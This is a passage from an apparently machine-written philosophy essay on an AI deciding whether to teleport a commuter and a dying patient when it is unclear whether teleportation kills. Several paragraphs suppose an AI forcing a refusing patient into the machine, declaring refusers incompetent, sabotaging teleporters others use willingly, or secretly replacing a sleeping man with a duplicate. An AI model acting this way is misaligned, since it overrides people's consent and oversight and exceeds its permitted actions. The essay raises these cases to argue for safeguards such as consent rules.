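These thresholds are so far apart that the AI does not need a precise estimate of *p*. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 53% of committed answers said that teleportation is death. If the AI used that figure for *p*, the commuter would lose about 21 years on average to save an hour, while the patient would gain more than 18 years. The AI would make the same two decisions if *p* were 1% or 99%.

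An hour on a train still has some value, so saving it is worth less than an extra hour of life. If it is worth half as much, the commuter's threshold falls to about 1 in 700,000. Parfit may also be right that identity is not what matters, in which case a fatal trip might not be much of a loss. If the AI thinks there is an even chance of this, the original threshold rises to about 1 in 175,000. With either change, the commuter should still take the train unless the AI is almost certain that teleporting is safe.

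For a commuter who wants to teleport every working day, the risk doesn't build up with each trip as it does with ordinary accidents. The trips are either all safe or all fatal, so if the machine kills him, it kills him the first time. If he would save an hour on 220 days a year for forty years, or 8,800 hours in total, he should accept a chance of death of up to about 1 in 41. But the AI has to consider more than the original commuter's interests. If the trips are fatal, each one kills whoever steps into the machine, and after forty years the AI will have killed 8,800 people.

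The size of the service matters too. If ten million people teleport once and there is a 1 in 350,000 chance that the machine kills everyone who uses it, the expected number of deaths is about 29, but the actual number will be either zero or ten million. A transport authority might tolerate 29 scattered accidents but refuse a tiny chance of killing ten million people.

An AI that weighed the probabilities would send the patient even if it was 90% sure that the trip would kill her. This is less shocking than it sounds, because surgeons sometimes perform operations that a dying patient has only a 10% chance of surviving, and nobody calls them killers when she dies. But a surgeon tries to keep the patient's body alive, whereas the scanner always destroys it. A supporter of an absolute ban could reasonably say that if the bodily criterion is correct, the AI has deliberately ended her life rather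 than merely risked it.

An absolute ban on killing still needs a threshold for how much risk of death counts, because an AI forbidden to take any such risk could not drive the commuter to the station. The philosopher Nicholas Agar faced this problem when he argued against uploading our minds to computers, based on John Searle's claim that machines cannot think, which would mean that anyone who uploaded might die. In a passage quoted by the think tank IEET, Agar wrote that we should not treat the probability that Searle is right as zero, and added, "This is all that the Wager requires". Levy replied in *Searle's Wager* that a rule against doing anything that might entail death covers too many actions to be a useful guide.

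Agar conceded the point, according to the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014). He modelled his argument on Pascal's wager about belief in God, but the possible gains and losses from uploading are finite, so uploading is irrational only if the risk of death is high enough. A ban on killing could include such a threshold, perhaps a 1 in a million risk of death. The AI could then drive people to the station but would refuse to teleport the commuter. It would also refuse to teleport the patient, because a fixed threshold doesn't depend on what she stands to gain.

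Williams thinks people should weigh their uncertainty about facts, such as whether pressing a button will give everyone a headache or produce a good meal, but not their uncertainty about what is valuable. The AI knows everything about how the teleporter works. If it is unsure only about which kind of continuity matters morally, then on this view it should do what is best according to the correct answer, which it doesn't know, rather than average the two possibilities. Williams is inclined to count doubts about how to apply a vague moral rule as factual if the epistemic theory of vagueness is right, but he says he knows of no compelling argument either way. Advice the AI could follow would be more useful, which is a reason to let it weigh doubts about value as well as doubts about facts.

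### Passengers who say no

Suppose the AI becomes almost certain that people survive the trip, but the patient refuses to go because she thinks it would kill her. The AI thinks she is giving up forty years of life because of a philosophical mistake. If it considers only her expected lifetime, it will force her into the cubicle. The ban on killing won't stop it, because it doesn't believe it would be killing her. The ban therefore gives objectors the least protection when the AI is most confident, and that confidence may come only from the majority label in its training data.

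A separate rule on consent does prevent this. The AI must not put a competent adult into the machine unless she has agreed, whatever it believes about her survival. Doctors follow a similar rule when a patient refuses a blood transfusion for religious reasons, even if they are sure her beliefs are false and she will die without it. The rule must be a constraint rather than a benefit to be weighed against others, because forty extra years of life would usually outweigh it.

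The rule also has to require informed consent. An AI convinced that the trip is safe could sincerely tell the patient so, and she might agree without learning that many well-informed people think it is fatal. The AI should tell her about the disagreement even if it thinks one side is wrong. It also shouldn't present earlier passengers' reports as proof of safety, since the reports would be the same even if the trip were fatal.

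Requiring consent also has drawbacks. The rule lets the patient die if she refuses the trip because she wrongly believes it would kill her. If the objectors are right that teleportation kills, the rule doesn't prevent the deaths of willing passengers. It also needs an exception for people who cannot consent, such as an unconscious patient. An AI too sure that teleportation is safe could abuse this exception by judging anyone who refuses to be incompetent, so someone else should make that judgment.

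The AI might instead become convinced that every trip is fatal. A ban on killing would then stop it from operating the machine, but because the ban covers only the AI's own acts, it would give the AI no reason to sabotage teleporters that other people were using willingly. If its developers had given it the goal of preventing as many killings as possible, it might sabotage them.

### When the AI does not know which reading is right

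The AI will probably not know whether the split comes from vagueness, different concepts or error. It could refuse everyone, ask each passenger, defer to a human authority, or set aside the word "killing" and protect whatever makes killing bad. For competent adults, these policies would have roughly the following effects.

| Policy | Commuter who wants to go | Patient who wants to go | Patient who refuses |
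|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everyone | Takes the train | Dies within a month | Stays |
| Ask the passenger | Teleports | Teleports | Stays |
| Defer to an authority | Waits for a ruling | May die before the ruling | Stays, if the authority requires consent |
| Protect what makes killing bad | Probably takes the train | Teleports | Stays, if her say over her own life is on the list |

If the AI refuses everyone, it never kills anyone by teleporter, on any criterion. Refusal harms the patient most, but the commuters' lost hours also add up. If ten million people could each safely save an hour a day, refusing them would waste more than 1,100 years of human time every day. Some of them would also turn to an operator that asked fewer questions.

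Asking the passenger works well if the plural reading is right, but if the error reading is right, it lets people risk their lives on a false belief. Suppose the commuter thinks he would survive, which makes him safe on the plural reading, and that the trip has a 50% chance of being fatal on the error reading. Ignoring the vague reading, the trip makes sense for him only if the error reading has less than about a 1 in 175,000 chance of being right. An adult is entitled to take bad risks with his own life, but that doesn't mean the AI has to help. It could decline to operate the machine without stopping him from going elsewhere.

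Deferring would give everyone the same public rule and wouldn't depend on views that the AI picked up in training. It would also be slow, as the stalled revision of the American law on brain death suggests, and the patient has only a month. Deferring suits the commuter better because he can wait much longer. But if the error reading is right and the trip is fatal, people will go on dying even after a legislature declares that they survive.

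To protect what killing takes from people, the AI would consider losses such as their future experiences, plans and relationships, and any say in what happens to them. It could refuse to erase a stranger's mind on these grounds without deciding whether erasure is killing. With the teleporter, somebody will carry out the traveller's plans and love his children. But his future experiences may matter most, and whether he loses them depends on whether the experiences on Mars will be *his*. People who disagree about whether teleportation kills him will disagree about that too.

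This policy is also the most dangerous if the AI has a bad theory of why killing is wrong. If it thinks that only plans and relationships matter, it might see nothing wrong with secretly destroying a man in his sleep and replacing him with a duplicate, perhaps an improved one. Developers can limit the danger by keeping the ban for everything that clearly counts as killing and using the list only to add protections in disputed cases. But then the list can't by itself justify sending the patient, because people who accept the bodily criterion think that sending her clearly counts as killing.

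The downsides of these policies are hard to compare because nobody has a common measure for forty years of life and the wrong of killing someone who asked you to. Williams, in *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*, argues that choices between conflicting values are themselves decisions under indeterminacy, so an AI could face the same kind of problem again when choosing a policy.

However, the AI doesn't have to treat the two passengers alike. It could refuse the commuter until there is a public ruling, and send the patient if she still wants to go after hearing both sides. If the trip is safe, the commuter has lost some time and the patient has gained forty years. If it is fatal, the commuter is still alive and the patient has lost a month. Someone who believes in an absolute ban will object that the AI may have killed the patient, and that neither her consent nor the little time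 she had left makes that acceptable.
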